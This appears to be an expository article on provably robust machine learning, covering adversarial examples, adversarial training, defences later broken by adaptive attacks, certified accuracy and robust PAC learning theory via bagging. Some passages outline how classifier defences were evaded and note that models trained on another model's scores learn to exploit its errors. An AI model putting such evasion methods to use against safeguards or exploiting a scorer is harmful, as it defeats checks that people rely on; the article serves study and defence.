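# Provable worst-case robustness in machine learning: learning algorithms that come with guarantees

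## What it means to prove a learner robust

In machine learning, a training procedure takes a large collection of labelled data, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them, and adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program labels most of the collection correctly. The result is a classifier (or, more generally, a predictor), and the usual test of a classifier is its error rate on new examples of the same kind. Robust learning also requires the classifier to be right when someone trying to cause a mistake has altered the input, the training data or the text that a model reads. Provable robustness adds a mathematical proof that no alteration from a stated set can cause a mistake.

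Research on robustness began with attacks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked programs that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious. Such a program gives each file a score and flags it if the score is positive. The attack starts from a malicious file and uses the gradient to find the small change that lowers the score fastest. It repeats this step while staying within a fixed distance of the original file. The detectors were easy to evade. An attacker who cannot see inside the detector can collect similar files, train a substitute and attack that instead.

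Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the classifier err. They searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. For every network and image they tried, they found one so slight that a viewer could hardly tell the changed picture from the original. Random changes do far less harm. On handwritten digits, the classifier still got 51% right under random noise that made the digits hardly readable, but got none right under adversarial changes about one sixteenth the size.

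### Average case and worst case

Testing with random noise measures a classifier's average performance over the possible changes, and adversarial search measures its performance on the worst of them. Which measure matters depends on who picks the inputs and how much harm a mistake does. If inputs arrive by chance, a classifier that errs on one input in a million errs about once in a million uses, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an adversary that FAR.AI researchers trained against KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. The adversary won 97% of its games after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

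Good average performance is also not enough when there is no attacker but a single failure can do irreversible damage. Testing does not help much here, because it finds the failures that are easy to find. Suppose the Nth way a system can fail takes 2^N seconds of search to find. A year of testing finds 24 failures. If everyday use exposes failures as quickly as testing does, a thousand copies of the system used for a year will then run into about ten more.

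Training can also put a model under adversarial pressure, even when no one involved is malicious. In many proposals for aligning AI systems with human intentions, one model scores the output of another, and training rewards the second model for high scores. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that this amounts to a search for outputs that the first model scores incorrectly.

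### Perturbation sets and three accuracies

A proof needs a precise statement of what the attacker may do. For each input x, the perturbation set U(x) contains every altered version that the attacker may substitute for x. In work on images, this set is usually an l_p ball, which contains all inputs within a distance epsilon of x. The l_infinity version limits the largest change to any single coordinate. A common limit for small colour images is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which lets every colour value shift by about 3% of the full range. The l_2 version limits the straight-line distance. For malicious PDFs, the natural set contains only files with material added, because deleting content may break the file. All of these sets are stand-ins for "changes that should make no difference", which nobody has a formula for, and a proof about one set doesn't cover alterations outside it.

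Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, a doctoral thesis, allows U to be any rule that assigns a nonempty set to each input. The robust risk of a predictor h, for examples (x, y) that arrive at random from a distribution D, is then

R_U(h; D) = Pr [ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ].

An example counts as an error if h misclassifies even one altered version z in U(x). When U(x) contains only x, robust risk is the ordinary error rate.

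Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large network, since U(x) is too big to search exhaustively. Researchers report three substitutes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a given collection of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and that also have a certificate, a proof that no allowed change to that input alters the prediction.

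In a hypothetical test set of 100 images, a classifier labels 90 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. Attacks find perturbations that cause errors on 35 of those 90, leaving an empirical robust accuracy of 55%. A verifier, a program that tries to prove a trained network robust at a given input, succeeds on 40 of the remaining 55, so certified accuracy is 40%. The other 15 images have neither a successful attack nor a proof, so true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. For the same classifier, a stronger attack that breaks 6 of the 15 would lower the upper bound to 49%, and a better verifier that proves 4 of the other 9 robust would raise the lower bound to 44%. A complete verifier, which always decides given enough time, would close the gap, but verification is NP-complete for common networks, meaning it belongs to a class of problems with no known fast algorithm.

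### Adversarial training

The most natural defence is to train on attacked examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, S for the allowed changes, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker chooses a change in S to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses θ to minimize that maximum (the outer minimum). The attack used projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the ball around x and repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss, moving back to the nearest point of the ball if the step left it. The trainer then adjusts θ to lower the loss at the point where the attack stopped, and goes on to the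 next batch of examples.

A small value of the whole expression would be a guarantee if the attack always found the true maximum, but it may not. Let M be the true maximum loss at some input. The attack returns one of the allowed changes, so the loss it finds is at most M. Adversarial training therefore reduces a lower bound on M, and the loss may still be high at a point in the ball that the attack never tried. A proof instead needs an upper bound on M, and that bound must be made small.

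Mądry and colleagues had decent evidence that their attack came close to the worst case. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered together without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated worse points might exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

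### The broken defences

Proofs are appealing partly because measurements of this kind have often failed to hold up. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued for robustness against an attacker who knows the whole network, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences owed their apparent strength to obfuscated gradients, which means they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Some contained a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some used a computation so long that the gradient vanished or exploded.

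Athalye and colleagues found a way around each trick. Some defences cleaned up the image with a non-differentiable filter before classifying it. For these, they ran the filter as usual but computed the gradient as if it did nothing. Since the filter's output closely resembles its input, the resulting gradient is only slightly wrong, and it is good enough for an attack that takes many steps. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the last one partly, and reduced accuracy to 5% or below on five of them. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a variant of it, which kept 15% against smaller changes.

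They left out two other papers from the conference whose security claims came with proofs. Experiments can show that one attack works, which is all an attacker needs, but they can't show that every attack fails, as a defender must.

Better testing did not fix the problem, although that was a reasonable hope at the time. The share of papers that evaluated their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then got past all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, and most of the defended networks did no better than an undefended baseline. They needed no new techniques. The usual fault in the original evaluations was reusing an attack tailored to an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new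 one.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, instead tested broadly, running a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all cases but one, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. One CIFAR-10 model had output scores so large that the gradient rounded to zero almost everywhere, so the standard attack had no gradient to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the model's predictions.

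By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper's benchmark tests whether an AI agent can produce a working attack when given a defence's paper and code. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", and the first results seemed to support this, with the best agent succeeding on 21% of the real defences. In the later conference version, several agents using models from 2025 together succeeded on 37% of the real defences and 87% of those rewritten as teaching exercises. A success on the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken, because some of the implementations may be weaker than the originals. Even so, empirical robust accuracy depends on the attacks available when it was measured, and attacks are becoming easier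 to automate.

Adversarial training has survived all this, but it has drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists three: it scales poorly to large models, protection against one type of change does not carry over to others, and accuracy on clean inputs falls. According to the same paper, certified methods tend to cover only changes too small for the eye to notice and to need a lot of computation.

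### Guarantees about algorithms and guarantees about predictions

"Provably robust" can mean two things that are easy to run together. It may describe a learning algorithm. In the simplest version that Montasser studies, one fixes a class H of predictors, a tolerated risk ε and a tolerated chance of failure δ. The guarantee is that some number m of training examples suffices, whatever the distribution D, provided that some member of H has zero robust risk on D. Given a random sample S of m examples, the algorithm A satisfies

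Pr [ R_U(A(S); D) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

When no member of H is perfect, the corresponding guarantee is that the learned predictor's robust risk is at most ε above that of the best member. A theorem of this form holds before anyone collects data. It doesn't identify which inputs fall in the bad fraction ε, and it no longer applies if the examples encountered in use come from a different distribution than the training examples.

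A certificate applies to one trained predictor at one input. The proof works on the finished classifier, so it doesn't depend on where the input came from or how the classifier was trained. It gives no information about other inputs, which may have no certificate. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that such a proof shows that a prediction is stable but not whether it is correct. A classifier that mistakes a lorry for a ship can have a valid certificate that it will make the same mistake under every allowed change to the picture. Certified accuracy therefore counts only certified inputs that the classifier also labels correctly, which can be checked on a test set with known answers but not in use.

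Brau and colleagues also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. For a linear classifier, which splits the input space with a flat boundary, a simple formula gives the distance to the boundary, so every prediction comes with an exact certificate. But if the inputs lie close to the boundary, those certificates only cover very small changes to the input.

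Certificates for individual test examples can be combined to bound the robust risk of a particular network. With 10,000 fresh test examples, a standard statistical inequality (Hoeffding's) implies with 95% confidence that the network's true robust accuracy on the distribution is no more than about 1.2 percentage points below its certified accuracy. A network with 60% certified accuracy thus has a robust risk of at most about 41%. A guarantee about what the same training procedure would produce on another problem requires a theorem about the algorithm.

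### What can stand in the way

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, give four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data, the computation may be intractable even with enough data, or the right algorithm may not have been found yet. Progress on the problem as it stands is possible only in the last case.

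Cases with no robust predictor are easy to construct. If allowed changes can turn a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into the same third picture, any label for the third picture is wrong for one of them. Less obviously, if a smooth function generates the data from high-dimensional random noise, most inputs must lie near a boundary between classes because of geometry alone. The distance depends on how much the function can magnify a change in the noise. Bubeck and colleagues doubt that this explains much about photographs, because people classify them robustly, or nearly so.

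The evidence on data points to a real but moderate cost. Bubeck and colleagues discuss an example by Schmidt and others in which two classes form two well-separated clouds in d dimensions. A single example is enough for ordinary learning, whereas robustness to l_infinity changes of constant size takes a number of examples that grows at least like √d. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and √d about 55. They also proved a bound in the other direction. Suppose that every task in some family has a classifier with robust risk at most δ, and that a list of F classifiers covers the whole family. Then picking the classifier on the list with the fewest robust errors on the training set gives a robust risk of at most δ + δ′, from a number of examples of the order of

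(δ + δ′) / δ′² × log F.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, because the probability that a bad classifier passes a test on n random examples shrinks exponentially in n. A moderate sample is therefore enough to rule out all the bad classifiers at once, even in an exponentially long list. The obstacle is computation, since going through such a list takes exponential time.

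Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that can be learned in the ordinary sense with a simple linear classifier. A modest sample also contains enough information to find a robust classifier, but finding one takes exponentially many steps for any algorithm in the statistical query model. Algorithms in this model can query averages over the data, which they receive with slight errors, but cannot access individual examples. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) likewise states that robust and ordinary learning need comparable amounts of data when a robust classifier exists and running time is unlimited, and that a gap between them opens when the algorithm has to be efficient.

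### How far a negative theorem reaches

An impossibility theorem applies only to learners that satisfy its assumptions. The statistical query model covers most standard methods, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks, but not the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Bubeck and colleagues believed that their task was hard for every efficient algorithm but could not prove it. Later the same year, in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) replaced the restriction to statistical query learners with a standard cryptographic assumption. They proved that, under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can robustly learn a new task they constructed to be hard. The theorem does not establish whether recognising photographs resembles that task.

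Experiments can mislead in a similar way, because trained networks can fail on a problem that has a robust solution. In one well-known test, networks had to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lay on. The trained networks had adversarial examples almost everywhere, even though comparing the point's distance from the centre with a threshold solves the problem robustly.

There are two ways around a negative theorem. One is to drop an assumption about the problem, such as the requirement that a learner succeed on every distribution. The other is to let the learner do something the theorem assumes it can't do, as in an example from Montasser's thesis. Any proper learner, meaning one that must output a member of the class it is learning, can fail at robust learning even on classes that are easy to learn in the ordinary sense. This includes the obvious method of picking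 the member with the fewest robust errors on the training set. The same classes become robustly learnable if the algorithm can output a majority vote among several members, which may not itself belong to the class.

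## Learning robustly from few examples by majority vote

In ordinary learning, the number of training examples a learner needs depends on how varied its class of predictors is. The standard measure of this variety is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold rule on a line labels every number at or above its cut-off +1 and every number below it −1. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but none labels the smaller of two points +1 and the larger −1, so their VC dimension is 1. An interval rule labels the numbers between two end points +1 and all others −1. Intervals can label two points in all four ways but not three points in all eight, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

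The guarantee for ordinary learning has the same form as the one for robust learning, with the error rate in place of the robust risk. Theorists call this PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". The learnable classes are exactly those with finite VC dimension. From here on, d stands for the VC dimension, not for the number of coordinates of an input. If some member of the class is perfect, the number of examples needed is of the order of

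(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The class may have infinitely many members, but on n points they produce at most about n^d different labelings. For example, a hundred points have 2^100 possible labelings, but thresholds produce only 101 of them. The argument for finite lists of candidates therefore carries over, and a moderate sample rules out all the bad members at once. The learner can pick any member with no errors on the training set, which weakens the guarantee by at most a logarithmic factor.

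The dual VC dimension, written d*, swaps the roles of points and predictors. It is the largest number of predictors for which every pattern of answers occurs at some point. Two overlapping intervals produce all four patterns, because some points lie in both, some in only the first, some in only the second and some in neither. Three intervals have six end points, which cut the line into at most seven pieces, too few for all eight patterns, so d* is 2 for intervals. It equals d for linear classifiers as well, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when d is 10. In robust learning, the number of voters a majority vote needs depends on d*.

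### A simple class that no proper learner can learn robustly

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it receives. For a training set of n examples, the construction starts with 3n points whose perturbation sets don't overlap. The correct label is +1 everywhere. For every choice of n of the 3n points, the class has one member that is wrong at a single point in each of the n chosen perturbation sets and answers +1 everywhere else. No two members share an error point.

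The VC dimension is 1 because the class cannot label any two points in all four ways. Doing so would require one member that answers −1 at both points and another that answers −1 only at the first. The first point would then be an error point of two members, which the construction rules out.

Suppose that the examples come from only 2n of the 3n points, each equally likely. Exactly one member of the class is robust on all 2n. After n examples, the learner has seen at most half of the points in use. A proper learner must output a member of the class, and every member fails at n of the 3n points. The learner can choose one that doesn't fail on the examples it has seen, but it can't tell which of the other points are in use. Its robust risk averages at least 1/4 over the possible distributions, and for at least one of them the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues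 then merged the classes for every n into a single class that still has VC dimension 1, so no amount of data is enough for a proper learner.

When n = 2, there are six points, A to F, and 15 members, one for each pair of points at which a member can fail. Suppose the distribution uses A, B, C and D, and the training set contains A and B. The six members that fail at CD, CE, CF, DE, DF and EF make no robust errors on the training set. Only the member that fails at EF is robust on the whole distribution. The member that fails at CD has a robust risk of 1/2 and the other four have 1/4 each, so a random choice among the six has an average robust risk of 1/4.

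Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which picks a member with the fewest robust errors on the training set, has no basis for choosing EF over the others. Ordinary learning is trivial here, since every member labels all six unaltered points correctly. Robust learning requires information about where the members fail under attack, and an example at A gives none about failures near C. The counting argument for ordinary learning fails for the same reason. It relies on a class of low VC dimension producing few labelings, but there can be extremely many patterns of robust errors even when the VC dimension is 1.

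A majority vote avoids this problem. Suppose the voters are the members that fail at CD, CE and DE, with robust risks of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Two of them fail at C, but at different perturbations, so any one perturbation fools at most one voter, and the other two outvote it. The same is true at D and E, and no voter fails at A, B or F. The vote is therefore correct on every perturbation of all six points and has a robust risk of zero. The vote is not itself a member of the class, because every member fails somewhere.

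Three copies of the same voter would be no better than one, so a learner has to produce sufficiently different voters from one training set without knowing where they fail.

### The first improper learner

Montasser and colleagues proved in the same paper that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets. Their algorithm first runs RERM on every subset of the training examples whose size is a fixed multiple of d, producing a pool of the order of n^d predictors. It then replaces each training example with all its perturbations. There may be infinitely many, but two perturbations with the same label are interchangeable if every predictor in the pool classifies them the same way. The algorithm therefore keeps one of each kind, and the dual VC dimension limits how many remain.

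The algorithm then uses boosting, a standard way to combine mediocre predictors into an accurate vote. In each round, it picks a predictor from the pool whose weighted error on the remaining perturbations is below 1/3, then shifts weight towards the perturbations that this predictor got wrong. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen predictors are right at each perturbation. A suitable selection of O(d*) of them (at most a constant times d*) still has a correct majority at every perturbation.

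The guarantee for new inputs comes from compression. The final vote depends only on the k training examples used to train its voters, where k is of the order of d × d*. All the other examples serve as a test. For a fixed choice of k examples, a vote with robust risk above ε gets the other n − k right with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−k), and there are at most n^k choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, a vote with no robust errors on the training set therefore has a robust risk of at most

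(k ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k).

This settled whether robust learning is possible, but the method needs too many examples and RERM calls to be practical. The number of examples grows with d × d*, which is exponential in d for the worst classes. When d is 10 and d* is 2,047, this product is 20,470, whereas the corresponding factor in ordinary learning is d, or 10. The number of RERM calls is on the order of n^d, or 10^30 for 1,000 examples and d = 10. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the number of examples could be linear in d, and suggested trying simpler ways of combining predictors, such as bagging.

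### Tolerance: competing against a slightly stronger attacker

One response was to relax the goal. A user who asks for robustness within a distance r rarely cares about the exact value of r. In learning with tolerance, the attacker may move an input by at most r, but the learner only has to do as well as the best member would against an attacker with the larger radius (1 + γ)r. If U(x) is the smaller ball and V(x) the larger one, the guarantee is

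R_U(learned predictor; D) ≤ min over h in H of R_V(h; D) + ε.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a very simple learner for this problem. It runs RERM once, using the larger balls. To classify an input z, it outputs the label that the resulting member gives to most of the small ball of radius γr around z.

The smoothing step removes isolated errors like those in the hard class above. Suppose that the smoothed predictor errs at some z within r of x. The member that RERM returned must then err on at least half of the small ball around z. By the triangle inequality, the small ball lies entirely inside the larger ball around x, and for inputs with p coordinates it fills a share (γ/(1+γ))^p of that ball's volume. An error region of this size can't avoid a well-chosen finite set of test points. The proof can therefore pretend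 that the attacker has only k options per input, and in that case RERM works with about d log k examples. The test points appear only in the proof, so the learner doesn't need to find them. Up to further logarithmic factors, the number of examples is

( d × [log d + p log(1 + 1/γ)] + log(1/δ) ) / ε.

This is linear in d, but p log(1 + 1/γ) can be large. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and a tolerance of 10%, it is about 7,400. Ashtiani and colleagues also proved that, for any radius and any number of coordinates, there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with tolerance. Some step that leaves the class, like the smoothing, is therefore unavoidable.

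### Bagging robust minimizers

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same procedure on many random resamples of the training set and takes a majority vote of the resulting predictors. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) proved that bagging solves the original problem, without tolerance and with as few examples as ordinary learning needs. The algorithm treats RERM as an oracle, a subroutine that always returns a correct answer, no matter how it computes it. Given n examples in a fixed order, the algorithm works as follows.

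1. Set the number of voters N to a constant times d* + log(1/δ).
2. For each voter, pick a whole number t at random from n/4 to n − 1.
3. Draw t examples at random, with replacement, from the first t examples.
4. Run RERM on this draw and keep the predictor it returns.
5. Output the majority vote of the N predictors.

If some member of the class has zero robust risk, then with probability at least 1 − δ the vote satisfies

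R_U(vote; D) ≤ C × ( d/n + log(1/δ)/n ),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the class, the distribution or the perturbation sets. To reach a robust risk of ε, the learner needs a number of examples of the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Apart from the constant, no method can do better for all perturbation sets, since ordinary learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x.

### Why the vote is robust

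An attacker facing a single predictor can search near x for that predictor's particular weak spot. Against a vote, the attacker has to find one altered input at which many predictors fail together. The first part of the proof puts this difference into symbols. Let f_S be the predictor that RERM returns on a random sample S of n examples, and let 1{...} be 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The supremum, written sup, is the largest value that a quantity takes or approaches. The expected robust risk of a single predictor is

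E over (x, y) of E over S of sup over z in U(x) of 1{ f_S(z) ≠ y }.

Because of classes like the one above, this can stay above a fixed constant however large n is. Montasser exchanges the supremum and the inner expectation:

E over (x, y) of sup over z in U(x) of E over S of 1{ f_S(z) ≠ y }.

The attacker now chooses z before the sample is drawn, and the inner expectation is the share of all possible RERM predictors that fail at z. This quantity is at most about d/n times a logarithmic factor.

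To see why, suppose a fixed rule φ assigns one perturbation φ(x) to every input x. If the attacker had to follow φ, the learning problem would be an ordinary one, with one altered input per example and a class whose VC dimension is still at most d. RERM makes no mistake at φ(x) for any example it trained on, so the classical theory bounds its average error on the altered inputs by about d/n. This bound holds for every φ that doesn't depend on the sample. One such φ sends each x to the perturbation at which the largest share of RERM predictors fail (or very nearly the largest, if there is no maximum), because that choice depends on the distribution and on how RERM breaks ties, but not on the sample.

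The second part of the proof moves from imaginary fresh samples to resamples of a single training set. Treat the training set itself as the distribution and draw n − 1 examples from it with replacement. The draw misses example i with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is always at least 1/e, or about 0.37. If the draw includes example i, RERM classifies all its perturbations correctly. Every failure at a perturbation z of x_i must therefore come from a draw without example i:

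Pr[failure at z] = (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) × Pr[failure at z, given that i is missing]
≥ (1/e) × Pr[failure at z, given that i is missing].

For each training example i, let s_i be the largest share of the voters trained without i that fail at any single perturbation of i. By the inequality, the average of s_i over the training set is at most e times the bound from the first part.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average μ is at least a in no more than a fraction μ/a of cases. A vote trained without example i fails on it only if at least half the voters fail at the same perturbation, which requires s_i ≥ 1/2. The share of examples on which this happens is at most twice the average of s_i, and so at most 2e (about 5.4) times the bound from the first part. An example left out of training has the same distribution as a new one, so this also bounds the expected robust risk of the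 vote.

The argument still needs three changes. Bounding the average square of the failure share removes the logarithmic factor. Varying t turns a statement about the average training set into one that holds with probability 1 − δ. Finally, running RERM on all n^n possible resamples would take too much computation, so the algorithm samples N of them. If N is of the order of d* + log(1/δ), the sampled vote shares are close to the true ones at every possible input at once. Thus d* affects only the amount of computation, and no longer multiplies the number of examples as it did in the 2019 learner.

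### The number of RERM calls

That leaves up to about 2^(d+1) calls for the worst classes. Montasser proved that far fewer calls are not enough in general, even though a vote of three predictors is enough for any class in ordinary learning. For every d and every number of examples, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls can have a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This holds even if the learner is improper and combines the returned predictors in an arbitrary way.

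The smallest case, with d = 1 and d* = 3, shows the main idea. Suppose two calls have returned the predictors f and g. The class has an input with correct label +1 at which f is wrong and g is right, and another with correct label −1 at which f is right and g is wrong. At both inputs, f predicts −1 and g predicts +1. Any rule that uses only these two predictions must give both inputs the same label, so it is wrong on one of them. In the general case, the proof splits up to d* − 1 returned predictors into two groups of at most 2^d − 1, one wrong at the first input and the other at the second. The construction also scatters many shuffled copies of such inputs over a domain much larger than the training set, so that the learner can't recognise them in some other way.

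The theorem applies to worst-case classes and to learners that access the class only through RERM, so it does not rule out a method that needs fewer calls because it exploits the structure of a particular class. When d* is close to d, the number of calls is modest. The tolerant smoothing learner also avoids the problem because it makes only one call. Montasser's bound on the number of examples improves on the tolerant one because it does not depend on p or γ, but for a class with a huge d*, the tolerant learner may well be the only one of the two that is practical to run.

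When no member is perfect, which is called the agnostic setting, Montasser calls RERM once to find the largest part of the training set on which some member makes no robust errors. Boosting then combines several bagged votes into a majority of majorities. The robust risk exceeds that of the best member by at most a constant times

√( d log²(n)/n + log(1/δ)/n ),

and the number of calls grows only by a factor of about log n.

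### A second proof

Montasser developed several of the ideas and proofs with the AI models ChatGPT Pro and Codex. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proves the central result, the same bound, with an argument that needs little more than counting. It uses a variant called binomial bagging, which keeps each training example with probability 1/2, runs RERM on the examples it kept, and takes a majority vote over all 2^n subsets.

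Suppose that q training examples are each misclassified under attack by the vote trained without that example. For each one, fix a perturbation at which that vote fails. Half of all subsets omit the example, and at least half of those produce a predictor that fails at the chosen perturbation, so at least a quarter of all subsets do. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets produce a predictor that fails at q/5 or more of the q chosen perturbations. When q is larger than d, a class of VC dimension d has at most (eq/d)^d patterns of failure on q points. Some pattern with at least q/5 failures must therefore arise from at least 2^n / (16 (eq/d)^d) subsets.

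Few subsets can produce such a pattern, though. RERM never fails on an example it was trained on, so each of these subsets has to omit all of the q/5 or more examples in question, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do. Comparing the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows only polynomially, so the inequality fails once q reaches 60d. At most 60d examples can therefore be misclassified in this way, whatever the size of the training set.

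Hanneke and Shaeiri also removed the logarithmic factors from the agnostic bound. They average the vote shares instead of rounding them to a label, and use held-out examples to choose the cut-off between the two labels. The number of examples needed is then on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε², again the same as in ordinary learning.

Their method also gives a condition under which a proper learner is enough. The projection number of a class is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of members, some member of the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than one in k of the collection dissent. If k is finite, the learner can replace the vote with such a member, and it needs on the order of (k d log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. In the merged class on which proper learners fail, k is infinite. Among all the members that the construction provides for one large sample size n,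 only one answers −1 at any given error point, and none does at the original 3n points. But no member of the merged class answers +1 at all of these points, because each member for n answers −1 at its own error points, and the members for every other sample size answer −1 at the original 3n points.

### What the guarantee requires in practice

Both proofs use the fact that a predictor trained on an example is right at every perturbation of it. Adversarial training, the usual substitute for RERM, doesn't ensure this. If the networks in a vote share errors that the attack used in training misses, the vote makes those errors too, and the theorem no longer applies. The result is therefore a reduction from efficient robust learning to efficient and exact RERM for the same class, as long as d* is not too large. Such minimizers exist for linear classifiers under common perturbation sets, but nobody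 has one for the large networks used on images.

The constants also matter. By the 60d bound, binomial bagging trained on n − 1 examples has an expected robust risk of at most 60d/n. With d = 10, a guarantee of 1% takes 60,000 examples, which is feasible. But a neural network's VC dimension usually exceeds its number of weights, and networks for CIFAR-10 often have millions of weights for 50,000 training images. The bound is then far above 1, so it gives no guarantee. Proofs of this kind tend to yield larger constants than necessary, but that alone can't explain a gap of several orders of magnitude.

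Even when the worst-case numbers of examples are equal, robust learning can need much more data than ordinary learning on some distributions. The bound covers the hardest distribution, but some distributions are unusually easy for ordinary learning and not for robust learning, as in the two-cloud example of Schmidt and others. For some perturbation sets, the bound is far too high. If the attacker may replace any input with any other, only a constant answer can be robust. A single example is then enough if some predictor is perfect under this attack, even for a class of infinite VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri list as an open problem finding a simple formula for the number of examples that a given class and perturbation set require.

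Neither paper reports experiments. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting, where further training lowers the robust loss on the training set but makes the network less robust on new images. Unlike in boosting, the voters can be trained in parallel, but the finished classifier has to run all of them on every input.

Even with a perfect RERM, the user gets no certificate for an individual prediction. The theorem limits how often an attacker can fool the vote. Even a lopsided vote can be wrong, because the attacker may have chosen an input on which the voters fail together. A proof that the prediction is stable would have to cover the vote at every allowed perturbation.

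## Robust linear classifiers and the cost of computing them

Bagging turns exact RERM into a robust learner, but the learner still has to compute RERM. For linear classifiers, also called halfspaces, it can do this efficiently under the usual perturbation sets. Seemingly small changes, such as wrong labels in the training data or a slightly richer class of predictors, can make RERM intractable.

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a weight, adds up the results to get a score w·x, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The VC dimension of this class equals the number of coordinates, so d stands for both here. In this section, ε is the attacker's radius, not the tolerated risk.

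### The worst-case margin

If the correct label is y (+1 or −1), the prediction is right when y(w·x) is positive. An attacker who adds v to the input changes this quantity to y(w·x) + y(w·v). The second term doesn't depend on x, so the attacker chooses the v in the ball that makes it most negative.

Under an l_infinity limit, the attacker can shift every coordinate by the full ε in the harmful direction. A coordinate with weight w_i then costs the classifier ε|w_i|, and the total cost is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ||w||_1. Under an l_2 limit, the best attack moves x a distance ε straight towards the boundary, which costs ε times the ordinary length of w, written ||w||_2. For any l_p ball, the worst-case margin is

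y(w·x) − ε ||w||_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

and the prediction survives every allowed change exactly when this number is positive.

A linear classifier with weights w = (3, −1) gives the input x = (1, 1), whose label is y = +1, a score of 2. Here ||w||_1 is 4 and ||w||_2 is √10, or about 3.16. If an attacker can change x by up to 0.4 in l_infinity norm, the worst-case margin is 2 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.4, so the prediction stays correct. With an l_infinity limit of 0.6, the margin is 2 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.4, and the attacker can make the prediction wrong by moving x to (0.4, 1.6). With an l_2 limit of 0.6, the worst-case margin is 2 − 0.6 × √10, or about 0.10, so the prediction stays correct. The worst-case margin reaches zero at a radius of 0.5 in l_infinity norm and about 0.63 in l_2 norm.

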